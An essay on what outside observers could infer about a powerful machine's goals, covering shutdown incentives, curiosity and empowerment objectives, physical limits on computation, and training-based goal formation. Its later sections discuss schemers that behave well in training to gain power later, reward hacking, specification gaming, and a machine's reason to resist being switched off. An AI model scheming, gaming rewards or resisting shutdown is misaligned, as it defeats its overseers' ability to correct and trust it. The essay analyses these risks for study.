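Suppose the explorers find a switch that would turn the machine off. If the machine has goals and could get the same result by staying on and doing nothing, it has no reason to want them to press the switch, and for many goals it has a reason to want them not to. The exceptions include a machine that has finished its work and one that wants to be switched off for its own sake. This argument doesn't require counting goals or states, because it relies only on the fact that the results the machine could get by staying on include the result of being switched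 off. The explorers can't infer from it how far the machine would go to stop them.

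## What large-scale information processing implies by itself

The predictions so far assumed that the machine on the moon has some goal. Even before learning anything about its goals, the explorers know that it does an enormous amount of computation. Several researchers have proposed goals that refer only to information, such as learning, keeping options open or avoiding surprise. If processing information were enough to give a system one of these goals, the explorers could infer from the machine's computation alone what it wants. They might also learn something from physics, because every computer needs energy and time, whatever it computes.

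### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a formula for curiosity. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode the record. Physicists do something similar. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, and anyone who knows it needs far less data to describe a thousand falling apples. The agent earns a reward each time its encoding improves:

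$$r(t+1) = C(p_t, h) - C(p_{t+1}, h)$$

- $h$ is the whole record up to time $t+1$.
- $p_t$ is the old compression program and $p_{t+1}$ is the improved one.
- $C$ is the number of bits that the record takes up under a given program.

The agent chooses actions that maximise the expected sum of these rewards over the rest of its life. Both programs have to encode the same record, so the agent gets no reward merely for having seen more. Suppose a log of moonquakes takes up 1,000 bits, and the agent discovers that the quakes follow the tides, so that 400 bits are enough. It gets a reward of 600 for the discovery, but none for the same log the next day.

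An agent like this gets no reward from watching a dark room, because it can already compress the view perfectly, or from watching a screen of white noise, because no amount of study will make the noise compressible. Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, and he soon saw that such an agent would concentrate on noise, where its errors never stop.

The digits of pi look random, and a learner that studied only short runs of them would never guess the next digit better than chance. Yet a short program generates them all. An agent driven by compression progress would earn a large reward for finding that program and would then have no reason to calculate more digits. If the machine on the moon has been printing digits of pi for a thousand years, this kind of curiosity is probably not its motive.

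Schmidhuber argues that every intelligent system with goals for the future should want to compress its observations, since whatever shortens the record of the past usually helps to predict what comes next. That makes compression an instrumental goal, but he builds it in as a reward to save the agent the huge amount of computing it might need to discover that curiosity is useful. He acknowledges that he is assuming compression is good and ignoring the possibility that curiosity harms the agent. In his full framework, the curiosity reward is combined with an external reward, which can be for anything. The designer also has to choose how to measure compression. One of his alternatives treats halving a program's running time as equal to saving one bit, and an agent with that measure would find different things interesting.

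### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, modifies AIXI, a theoretical agent that needs a teacher to give it rewards. Orseau's agent has no teacher, and its goal is to explore its world completely. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he gives another advantage. Some advanced agents would seize control of their own reward signal, but an agent can't fake knowledge that way, because it learns nothing from feeding itself a signal it already knows.

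There are two versions of the agent, which *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares. An entropy-seeking agent prefers observations that it considers improbable. An information-seeking agent prefers observations that will change its mind about what kind of world it is in. In symbols, they maximise

$$V_{\text{ent}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \xi(e)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{inf}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid e)\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid e)}{w(\nu)}\right]$$

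- $e$ is what the agent will observe up to some fixed time.
- $\nu$ is one possible world, and $w(\nu)$ is the probability that the agent gives it now.
- $w(\nu \mid e)$ is the probability that the agent will give that world after observing $e$.
- $\xi(e)$ is the probability of the observation, averaged over all the worlds.

Suppose a sealed box contains either iron or ice, with equal probability. Opening it is worth 1 bit to either agent. Next to the box, a display shows one of eight equally likely symbols at random every second, and both agents know that it is random. The entropy-seeking agent gets 3 bits for every second it watches. The information-seeking agent gets nothing from the display, because it learns nothing new about the world from the symbols.

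The entropy-seeking agent therefore never opens the box. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows similar behavior on a small grid. A tile next to the starting square gives off random signals. The entropy-seeking agents stop exploring and watch it indefinitely, while the information-seeking agent ignores it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the two goals coincide if the agent considers only deterministic worlds, so an observer would see a difference only when the agent has to deal with chance.

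Orseau et al. show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. Avoiding traps is another case of instrumental convergence, since a trapped agent can't go on exploring. But what counts as learning depends on the probabilities $w(\nu)$ the agent starts with. For example, an agent that gives almost all its probability to worlds with complicated chemistry and simple stars will spend its time on chemistry.

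### Empowerment and causal entropy

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the amount of information that an agent could send through the world from its own actions to its own later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)}\, I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the agent's present situation, $A$ is its action or series of actions, and $S'$ is its sensor reading afterwards. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits the sensor reading reveals about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

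For example, a robot on a grid can try to move one square north, south, east or west. In the open, the four moves lead to four different squares, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and the robot stays where it is, so there are only three different results and its empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. If every action leads to the same state, empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out. A robot that seeks empowerment will therefore move out of corners and avoid getting stuck.

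The formula scores situations but doesn't specify what the agent does with its options. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, notes that the mix of actions that achieves the maximum differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. The robot goes where it could have a large effect if it chose to, rather than wandering at random in the open to use up its two bits.

Empowerment resembles the power that Turner and colleagues define, but it counts distinguishable results, whereas their measure averages over reward functions. It is also limited to what the agent can sense. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but has no sensor that registers where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) therefore includes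 in its formula a sensor that selects which parts of the world the agent seeks to control. The machine on the moon would seek control over whatever its makers connected its sensors to, whether rocks on the plain or passing comets. An agent's makers therefore choose a large part of its goal when they choose its sensors and how far ahead it looks.

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer made a bolder claim in a physics paper of 2013. They proposed a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system towards states from which it has more possible futures:

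$$F(X) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)$$

$S_c$ is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state $X$ during time $\tau$. The gradient $\nabla_X S_c$ points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. In simulations of this force, a particle moved to the middle of its box, and a pole hinged to a cart swung upright and stayed there, because an upright pole can then move in more ways than a hanging one. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the results as apparently intelligent behaviour in a wide range of systems.

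Nobody has seen a real pole rise like this without a motor. The researchers added the force to the simulations themselves, so the simulations do not show that physics gives every system a preference for open futures. The mathematics is also in dispute. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that if time passes in discrete steps and the random disturbances are the same in every state, the path entropy doesn't depend on where the system starts, so no state has more futures than another and the force is zero. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, considers it only partly true that the behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths.

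### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from survival. A living thing has to stay within a narrow range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. If it has a model of the sensations that are normal for it, then staying alive means avoiding sensations that are improbable under the model. Friston calls the improbability of a sensation "surprise". It is hard to calculate directly, so he proposes that brains minimise an upper limit on it, the free energy:

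$$F = -\log p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big]$$

- $o$ is the sensory input, and $-\log p(o)$ is its surprise under the model.
- $s$ is the hidden cause of the input.
- $q(s)$ is what the agent currently believes about that cause.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far those beliefs are from the ones that the input justifies. It is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise.

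The agent can reduce $F$ by improving its beliefs or by acting to change the input. A fish on a beach can do both, by realising where it is and by flopping back towards the sea.

The best-known objection is that such an agent should go into a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing there would surprise it. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012, in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, that surprise depends on the creature's model. Humans expect to eat, move about and see other people, so a week in a dark room without food would be extremely surprising to them. Only a creature whose model leads it to expect dark rooms would settle in one.

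The reply answers the objection, but it makes expectations serve as desires, so the principle fits any goal that someone can write as an expectation. If the machine on the moon has a model in which the plain has a tower on it with a probability of 99 per cent, an empty plain has a surprise of $-\log_2 0.01 \approx 6.6$ bits, and a plain with a tower has almost none. The machine will therefore reduce its surprise by building a tower. If the model had "dish" in place of "tower", it would build a dish. If the principle applies to everything that persists, it also applies to a rock, which remains in the states that are normal for rocks. This makes it empty in the same way as the claim that everything maximises some utility function.

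### Intelligence as its own end

The British philosopher Nick Land denies that intelligence can serve just any goal. In blog posts from around 2013, he argued that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one devoted to anything else. In his view, self-preservation, resource acquisition and self-improvement are the only ends that matter in the long run. He holds that every final goal in nature began as a means to something else, and that looking for purposes outside nature is unscientific. On this view, an advanced intelligence would want more intelligence for its own sake.

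Evolution has turned some means into ends, such as the enjoyment of food. But Land's conclusion needs competition that never stops. A machine that wants towers could put all its effort into self-improvement while rivals threaten it, then build towers once it is safe. It loses to Land's intelligence only if there is always another rival and further improvement is always more useful than anything else. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) expects something similar among software minds competing for limited computing power: those with the goal of acquiring resources would spread and the others would perish. His prediction is about what survives in a crowded society, so the explorers can't use it to infer what a solitary machine would want.

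Hutter also doubts that anyone can define rationality without mentioning a goal. He observes that a program that churns out true statements without ever using them is not very intelligent. He and Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. An agent that wanted only to be more intelligent would therefore be increasing its ability to achieve goals without having any other goal to achieve. The orthogonality thesis allows for such an agent. But AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's definition, so the agent would have less and less left to gain as it approached that limit.

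### Whether any of these goals comes from the processing itself

If one of these goals followed from processing information, every large information processor would have it, and all of them would behave alike in the same situation. For example, suppose a machine could go to a dark room, a screen of random noise, or a panel of levers that move cranes in ways it already understands perfectly.

| Goal | Dark room | Random noise | Familiar levers |
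|---|---|---|---|
| Compression progress | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain |
| Entropy-seeking | Nothing to gain | Stays indefinitely | Nothing to gain |
| Information-seeking | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain |
| Empowerment | Little influence | Cannot affect the noise | Prefers this |
| Free energy | Depends on what it expects | Depends on what it expects | Depends on what it expects |

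The same computer could run any of these agents or their opposites. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of empowerment, the machine would seek out positions that leave it few options, and finding them would take just as much calculation. The amount of processing therefore can't determine the goal. Each of these proposals is an objective that a designer might choose or that evolution might favour. The free-energy principle comes closest to being a general truth about systems that persist, but it does so by leaving open what the goal is.

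Learning, keeping options open and gaining influence are useful for many other goals, so an explorer who sees the machine doing these things should be slow to conclude that it wants them for their own sake.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in heat. Before an erasure, a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the memory has gone down, and the entropy of something else has to go up by at least as much. If the computer gets rid of it as heat at temperature $T$, the cost per bit is at least

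$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, it is a hundred times less.

The Sun gives off about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts. A machine that used all of it to erase bits could erase at most

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{47}$$

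bits per second at 300 K, and about $1.3 \times 10^{49}$ at 3 K. The colder machine would have to be vast, because cold surfaces radiate very slowly. A sphere that radiates the Sun's whole output at 300 K has a radius of about 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. At 3 K, with the background radiation at 2.7 K warming it from outside, the radius is about half a light-year.

These figures limit erasures, not computation itself. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, explain that a computer can in principle calculate without erasing bits by working reversibly. It keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its memory to its starting state. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and prepare fresh memory, so even a very advanced machine would need some energy that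 it can't recover.

### Speed, size and signal delay

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, works out how far the speed of light, the quantum scale and gravity restrict any computer. A system with energy $E$ needs a time of at least $\pi\hbar/2E$ to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where $\hbar$ is Planck's reduced constant. The number of operations per second is therefore at most

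$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

One kilogram of matter has an energy of $mc^2$, or about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which limits it to about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Unlike Landauer's limit, this one depends on the energy the matter contains rather than the energy it uses up. Reaching it would require all of that energy to take part in the computation, and Lloyd warns that we may never reach such limits.

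One kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit would perform more operations per second than the number of bits the Sun's entire output could erase per second at 300 K. If it made even one error in every 1,000 operations, that much power could not erase them all. Heat would probably limit a real machine long before it reached Lloyd's speed.

Anders Sandberg described another conflict in a 1999 essay about "Jupiter brains", imaginary computers the size of a planet. Adding matter provides more memory and processors, but they end up further apart. Jupiter is about 140,000 km across, so light takes nearly half a second to cross it. A processor running at a billion steps per second would go through almost 500 million steps while waiting for a signal from the other side. Packing everything more tightly shortens the delay, but the same heat then has to escape through a smaller surface. The two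 spheres that radiate the Sun's output are much larger than Jupiter, so a signal needs about half an hour to cross the warm one and nearly a year to cross the cold one.

A very large mind therefore can't be both fast and closely unified. If each step of its work depends on the state of the whole, each step has to wait for signals to cross the whole. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a cluster of galaxies, which a message takes 326 million years to cross. They note that this delay hinders some goals much less than others. A civilisation that wants many separate happy minds can let each region work at its own pace, without waiting to update a single global state before every step.

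The delay is small for the machine on the moon, since light crosses a mountain range 300 km long in a thousandth of a second. But a fast processor can take a million steps in that time, so the explorers can expect the machine to do much of its calculation locally. They can't infer from this that the machine is many agents, because its parts could all serve one goal, much as the branches of a company do.

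### Waiting for a colder universe

The universe is cooling as it expands, and under Landauer's formula, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that a civilisation that wants as much computation as possible should gather resources early and then wait. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It could explain why humans see no aliens, even if aliens exist, because they would be mostly inactive.

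The background radiation is now near 3 K. In about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ years it will have cooled to a final temperature of about $2.7 \times 10^{-30}$ K, set by the accelerating expansion of space. A joule would then be enough to erase about $10^{30}$ times as many bits as it is today. On this estimate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe converted now.

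Sandberg and colleagues think a real civilisation would gain less, because at around $10^{-30}$ K the heat from a single erasure would take about $10^{17}$ years to radiate away. Their more realistic example uses a temperature of $10^{-8}$ K, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. An erasure would then take about 300 million times less energy than at 3 K.

The hypothesis also assumes that the sleepers control a large region, can keep newcomers out, have settled their internal disagreements, and care about the distant future. Astronomers could test it, since a civilisation saving its resources should interfere with natural processes that scatter matter beyond recovery.

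*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that the hypothesis gets the physics wrong. Erasing errors uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The background temperature matters only if the computer has to dump its entropy into the background, and today's universe has plenty of other places to put it.

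Suppose the machine on the moon has a hot rock and a cold rock. It can run an engine on the heat that flows from one to the other and use the work to erase bits, moving their entropy into the cold rock. It can continue until both rocks are at the same temperature. If the machine works reversibly, the number of erasures is

$$N = \frac{S_{\max} - S}{k\ln 2}$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the rocks at the start and $S_{\max}$ is their entropy once they have reached a common temperature. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. The machine can do all this now and lose nothing by not waiting.

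According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting pays only when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up all the differences within it. It then has only a reservoir at a uniform temperature $T_R$ and the background at a lower temperature $T$. Let $x = T_R/T$, so that $x$ is 2 when the reservoir is twice as warm as the background. If the reservoir has a constant heat capacity $C$, the number of erasures still available is

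$$N = \frac{C\,(x - 1 - \ln x)}{k\ln 2}$$

The bracket comes to 0.31 if the civilisation acts when the background is at half the reservoir's temperature, and to 94.4, about 300 times as much, if it waits until the background is a hundred times colder than the reservoir. A civilisation that acts early can't make up the difference by continuing as the background cools, because its reservoir then stays at almost the same temperature as the background.

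Even at that stage, the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another reservoir instead of waiting. It could keep doing this for as long as it had matter to make containers, so the cooling of the universe gives it a reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless.

Bennett and colleagues admit that their model leaves out much about the real cosmos, and that a better one might undermine both arguments. But their objection to the original reasoning requires only that hot and cold things exist now. They clearly have the stronger argument about the present.

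If the aestivation argument were right, a machine that valued computation and could wait would be dormant, so the explorers could take a machine's activity as evidence that it wanted something else or was in a hurry. After the correction, its activity is not evidence against its valuing computation. A machine that wanted to save negentropy would still have a reason to work slowly, because running a computation faster produces more entropy per step.

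### What depends on valuing computation

The limits on erasure, speed and signals apply to any machine that computes, whether or not it values computing. How much it will compute depends on its goals. A machine that values computation for its own sake has a reason to turn all the material it can spare into computers. A machine that values building towers needs computers to design them and manage the work, but at some point the material for another computer would serve its goal better as part of a tower.

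Sandberg and colleagues argue that information processing and storage are a good measure of the potential for almost any kind of value, because happiness and knowledge both require information processing and even an action leaves the world in a distinguishably different state. This is plausible for goals about minds. It is much less plausible for a goal such as building towers, since a plan for a tower takes up the same amount of memory whether the machine builds one tower or a million.

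They accept that their scenario would fail if a civilisation could turn energy into value without computing. Bennett and colleagues disagree with that too, because moving matter into position produces friction, which uses up negentropy just as errors do. A civilisation that makes sculptures out of galaxies therefore has the same reasons to wait or not to wait as one that computes. Whether waiting makes sense depends on how patient the entity is and whether it can always use more negentropy. For example, a machine that wants only 400 towers on the plain would gain nothing from a multiplier of $10^{30}$.

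### Common limits and similar minds

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in his 1985 essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that humans could talk with aliens because aliens would think somewhat like humans. All intelligent problem-solvers face limits on space, time and materials. To plan within these limits, they need efficient ways to represent objects, causes and goals, and to remember procedures that have worked.

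He added that some ideas are much simpler than any others that do the same job, so any mind searching from simple ideas to complicated ones will find them first. As evidence, he described exploring the behaviour of very small Turing machines, the simplest abstract computers, with Daniel Bobrow. Most did nothing interesting. Among the few that did, the striking behaviour amounted to counting. An alien that explores simple processes should therefore find arithmetic, whatever its body is like.

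Even a machine the size of a mountain range has to use shortcuts, because some problems need more computing power than any machine could have. Hutter remarks that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player, and that it is easy to invent games that are harder still. The machine may well share some of its shortcuts with humans.

Minsky's argument gives the explorers reason to expect that the machine can count, distinguish causes from effects and break large tasks into smaller ones, as humans do. They can't conclude that it shares any human goal, because arithmetic is equally useful for building towers and for calculating the digits of pi. Having these concepts in common would still help them ask the machine what it wants, if it is willing to answer.

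### What outsiders could observe

Hutter considers what people would see if they watched from outside as a society of software minds grew. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion. As the society sped up, they would fall further behind, until they could measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as its energy use. He doubts that they could still tell that intelligence was involved.

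He supports this by arguing that the society would have good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory. Perfectly compressed data looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would have allowed further compression. As the society became more efficient, outsiders would therefore understand less of its signals. This applies most strongly to communication inside the system. A machine that wanted strangers to understand it could send something simple and repetitive, and a machine that moves rock leaves results that anyone can see.

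Outsiders could also see whether the system was using more matter. Hutter distinguishes inward growth, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from outward growth, in which more and more matter becomes computers. Inward growth might be just an interesting physical phenomenon to outsiders. Outward growth would force them to compete with the system for resources, and he thinks they would lose.

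The explorers can survey the plain each year to see whether the machine is spreading, and they can measure its heat. If it radiates $10^{15}$ watts at 300 K and sheds entropy only through that radiation, it erases at most $3.5 \times 10^{35}$ bits per second. It might be doing many more operations than that if they are reversible, or far fewer if its hardware is wasteful. The heat from erasing those bits would be the same whether the machine was calculating digits of pi, simulating its makers' lives or planning the next tower.

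## What an entity's origin says about its goals

The explorers could learn much more about the machine's goal from a buried workshop or a layer of fossils than from its heat. A find like that would be evidence of how the machine came to exist, and some goals are more likely to come from one kind of origin than from another. The probability of a goal $g$ is then

$$P(g)=\sum_o P(o)\,P(g\mid o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible origins. Suppose the explorers judge that 90 per cent of evolved minds value their own survival for its own sake, but only 10 per cent of designed minds do. If they consider evolution and design equally likely, the probability that the machine values its survival in this way is 50 per cent. If they then dig up the remains of simpler machines that competed and reproduced, and raise the probability of evolution to 90 per cent, it becomes 82 per cent. These numbers are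 invented, but explorers who had studied other evolved and designed systems could replace them with real observations. A list of conceivable goals gives them nothing to observe.

### Evolved aliens and artificial minds

Bostrom would not be surprised if an intelligent alien that evolved had motives related to food, air, injury, disease, predators, reproduction or its young. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake. He thinks it would be easier to build a mind whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human values.

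Knowing that a mind evolved is a poor guide to the details of what it wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently forgot that a giant insect with a different evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. An observer could reasonably expect an evolved insect to want a mate, but would need to know about its ancestors to say what kind.

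Evolved minds can also stop serving the function they evolved for, as people do when they use contraception. And the explorers can't conclude that an entity evolved just because it protects itself, since a designed machine that wants to build towers also has a reason to keep itself in repair.

### Plans and templates

If the explorers found the makers' plans in the workshop, they would know what the makers intended, but they could infer the machine's goal from this only by assuming that the makers succeeded. Designers often reward something that is easier to measure than what they want. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Someone who knew only the designers' intentions would have expected healthy plants.

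The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad objects that this assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions. He gave the same aim to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can work out what people mean, but weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because the model only described its choice, and a system can understand an intention without sharing it.

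A scanned human brain in the workshop would also help the explorers narrow down the machine's goals. Bostrom pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. Learning that the machine began as a copy of a human would therefore make most conceivable goals very unlikely, even if nobody knew which human. However, copying or enhancement could damage the original's motives. Bostrom also notes that software minds could swap memories and rewrite their personalities. A population of them might end up as a "functional soup" with no lasting individuals, which would leave the explorers with a human template but no particular mind to compare it with.

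### Three goals that earn the same reward

Makers can also train a machine rather than write down its goal. In modern AI, training usually means adjusting the numbers in a neural network, a little at a time, so that its behaviour scores better. The adjustments depend on what the network does, so makers can't directly reward it for wanting the right thing.

Suppose the makers wanted shelter from meteorites. They trained the machine at a test site, where a camera sent it a reward signal whenever it finished a tower, and every tower sheltered somebody. The machine could have come to want people to have shelter, as its makers intended, or to want towers, or to want the reward signal itself. One explorer gives these goals the prior probabilities in the table and thinks each would have produced the observed training behaviour with probability 0.8.

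| Goal | Before | Probability of the training behaviour | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter for people | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Towers | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Reward signal | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.80, gives the last column. Because all three goals fit the behaviour equally well, the explorer ends up with the probabilities she started with. A colleague who started with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would also keep his, and a thousand more towers at the test site would not bring their estimates any closer.

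Suppose the people leave, the camera stays on, and the machine keeps building empty towers. If the probability of this is 0.05 when the goal is shelter and 0.90 when it is towers or reward, the first explorer's probabilities become about 1 per cent for shelter, 62 per cent for towers and 37 per cent for reward. Towers and reward stay in the ratio of 5 to 3 because the camera still rewards every tower.

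Langosco and colleagues produced a simple case of this in 2022. According to Thorstad, they trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes become rarer as systems train in more varied environments, and that a language model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to make this one.

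Varied training helps because it is more likely to include situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. If the makers had sometimes put towers where nobody needed them and withheld the reward, a machine that wanted towers would have scored worse than one that wanted to provide shelter. But a competent machine that wants reward would still score well after any such change, because it tries to do whatever the makers reward.

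### The counting argument

One proposal for setting the prior probabilities is to count goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later and use it for their own ends. A machine that wanted only digits of pi, or only paperclips, might build excellent towers if it expected its makers to scrap it otherwise. An AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

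Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version. He claims only that there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example about survival, in which only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with ours, so we should expect an incompatible one unless we have a good reason to expect otherwise.

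Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that give the right answers to those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these functions are useless on new problems. Counting them would lead us to expect the network to memorise the examples without learning to add. In practice, such networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

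Networks that fit their training data but fail on everything else can exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended at one that got 98.5 per cent of new cases right. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities is a bad guide because it treats them as equally likely, the same assumption that misled the explorers when they counted tower colours. They put the probability that AIs will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

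Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal in a separate "slot" that training could have filled with anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor once objected to the theory of natural selection that a frog that snaps at flies eats exactly as well as one that snaps at small black dots, as long as most of the dots are flies. He concluded that nothing could select for one over the other. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about which the frog wants. Evolution selects for frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think the same is true of training.

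Even a system that contains an explicit objective may not pursue it as a planner would. In one thought experiment, a language model in hospital software proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough proposals, the chosen plan might be to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It would probably not be a scheme to blackmail the hospital, because the second program learned to recognise features of past plans, and nothing in that training would make it give blackmail an extreme score.

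Comments on the essay defend counting programs instead of functions. One commenter points out that a short program leaves many bits free to take any value, so simple functions correspond to more programs than complicated ones do. Counting programs therefore predicts that networks will learn to add. It may still favour schemers, because almost any goal would lead a sufficiently capable schemer to give the right answers in training. Another commenter replies that the counting then adds little to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

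The same commenter describes a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and when the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went right. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training runs, the problem went away. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those runs, and the agent learned none of them.

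Belrose and Pope are right that we can't infer a probability from a raw count. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is very unlikely. Their parody also concerns networks that fail on ordinary new problems. The machine that wants shelter, the one that wants towers and the one that wants reward would all solve new problems from the same test site, so the makers couldn't use those problems to find out which machine they have.

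### What training selects

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about this called the behavioural selection model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model focuses on "cognitive patterns", meaning anything inside an AI that drives its choices. Some patterns would make the AI act during training in ways that cause training to keep them, and these are more likely to control the AI once people put it to use. The post describes several kinds of pattern that would do well.

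- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or want influence after training, for its own sake. The machine that wants the camera's signal is one.
- *Schemers* want influence after training as a means to some other long-term goal, such as calculating digits of pi.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower aims that happened to pay off in training, such as making towers tall, keeping the site tidy and flattering the inspectors.

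All three would behave the same way during training, including cheating when that earned more reward, but they could behave very differently afterwards. Given a chance to disable the camera and take over the test site, a schemer might take it, while a kludge would probably have no goal that this would serve. It therefore matters why current AIs exploit loopholes to score well, a habit known as reward hacking. If a system does this because it wants reward, its behaviour is a warning about what a more capable version would do to get it, whereas in a kludge it may remain a bad habit limited to particular situations.

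The model narrows down the possible goals but doesn't single one out, because selection favours all three kinds. The post also says it leaves out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, though this reflection might turn out to be their main cause. Much of what humans want comes from culture rather than from the conditions in which their ancestors evolved, and the post says something similar is likely for AIs that can remember, communicate and influence their own learning.

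### Characters learned from human text

Language models partly inherit their character from the text they are trained on. Before they are trained with rewards, they learn to predict an enormous amount of text, and modelling what kind of person is writing helps them predict what that person will say next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, summarise a body of theory that says models learn many possible characters in this way and then play one of them in conversation. Later experiments suggest that these characters are not just superficial, because they correspond to stable patterns inside the model that affect many parts of its behaviour.

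If that is right, the best place to look for a language model's goals is in human writing, and its goals should be much closer to human goals than randomly chosen ones would be. The explorers could reason similarly if they learned that the machine had been trained on its makers' libraries, but they would still have to find out which of the many characters in those libraries it was playing.

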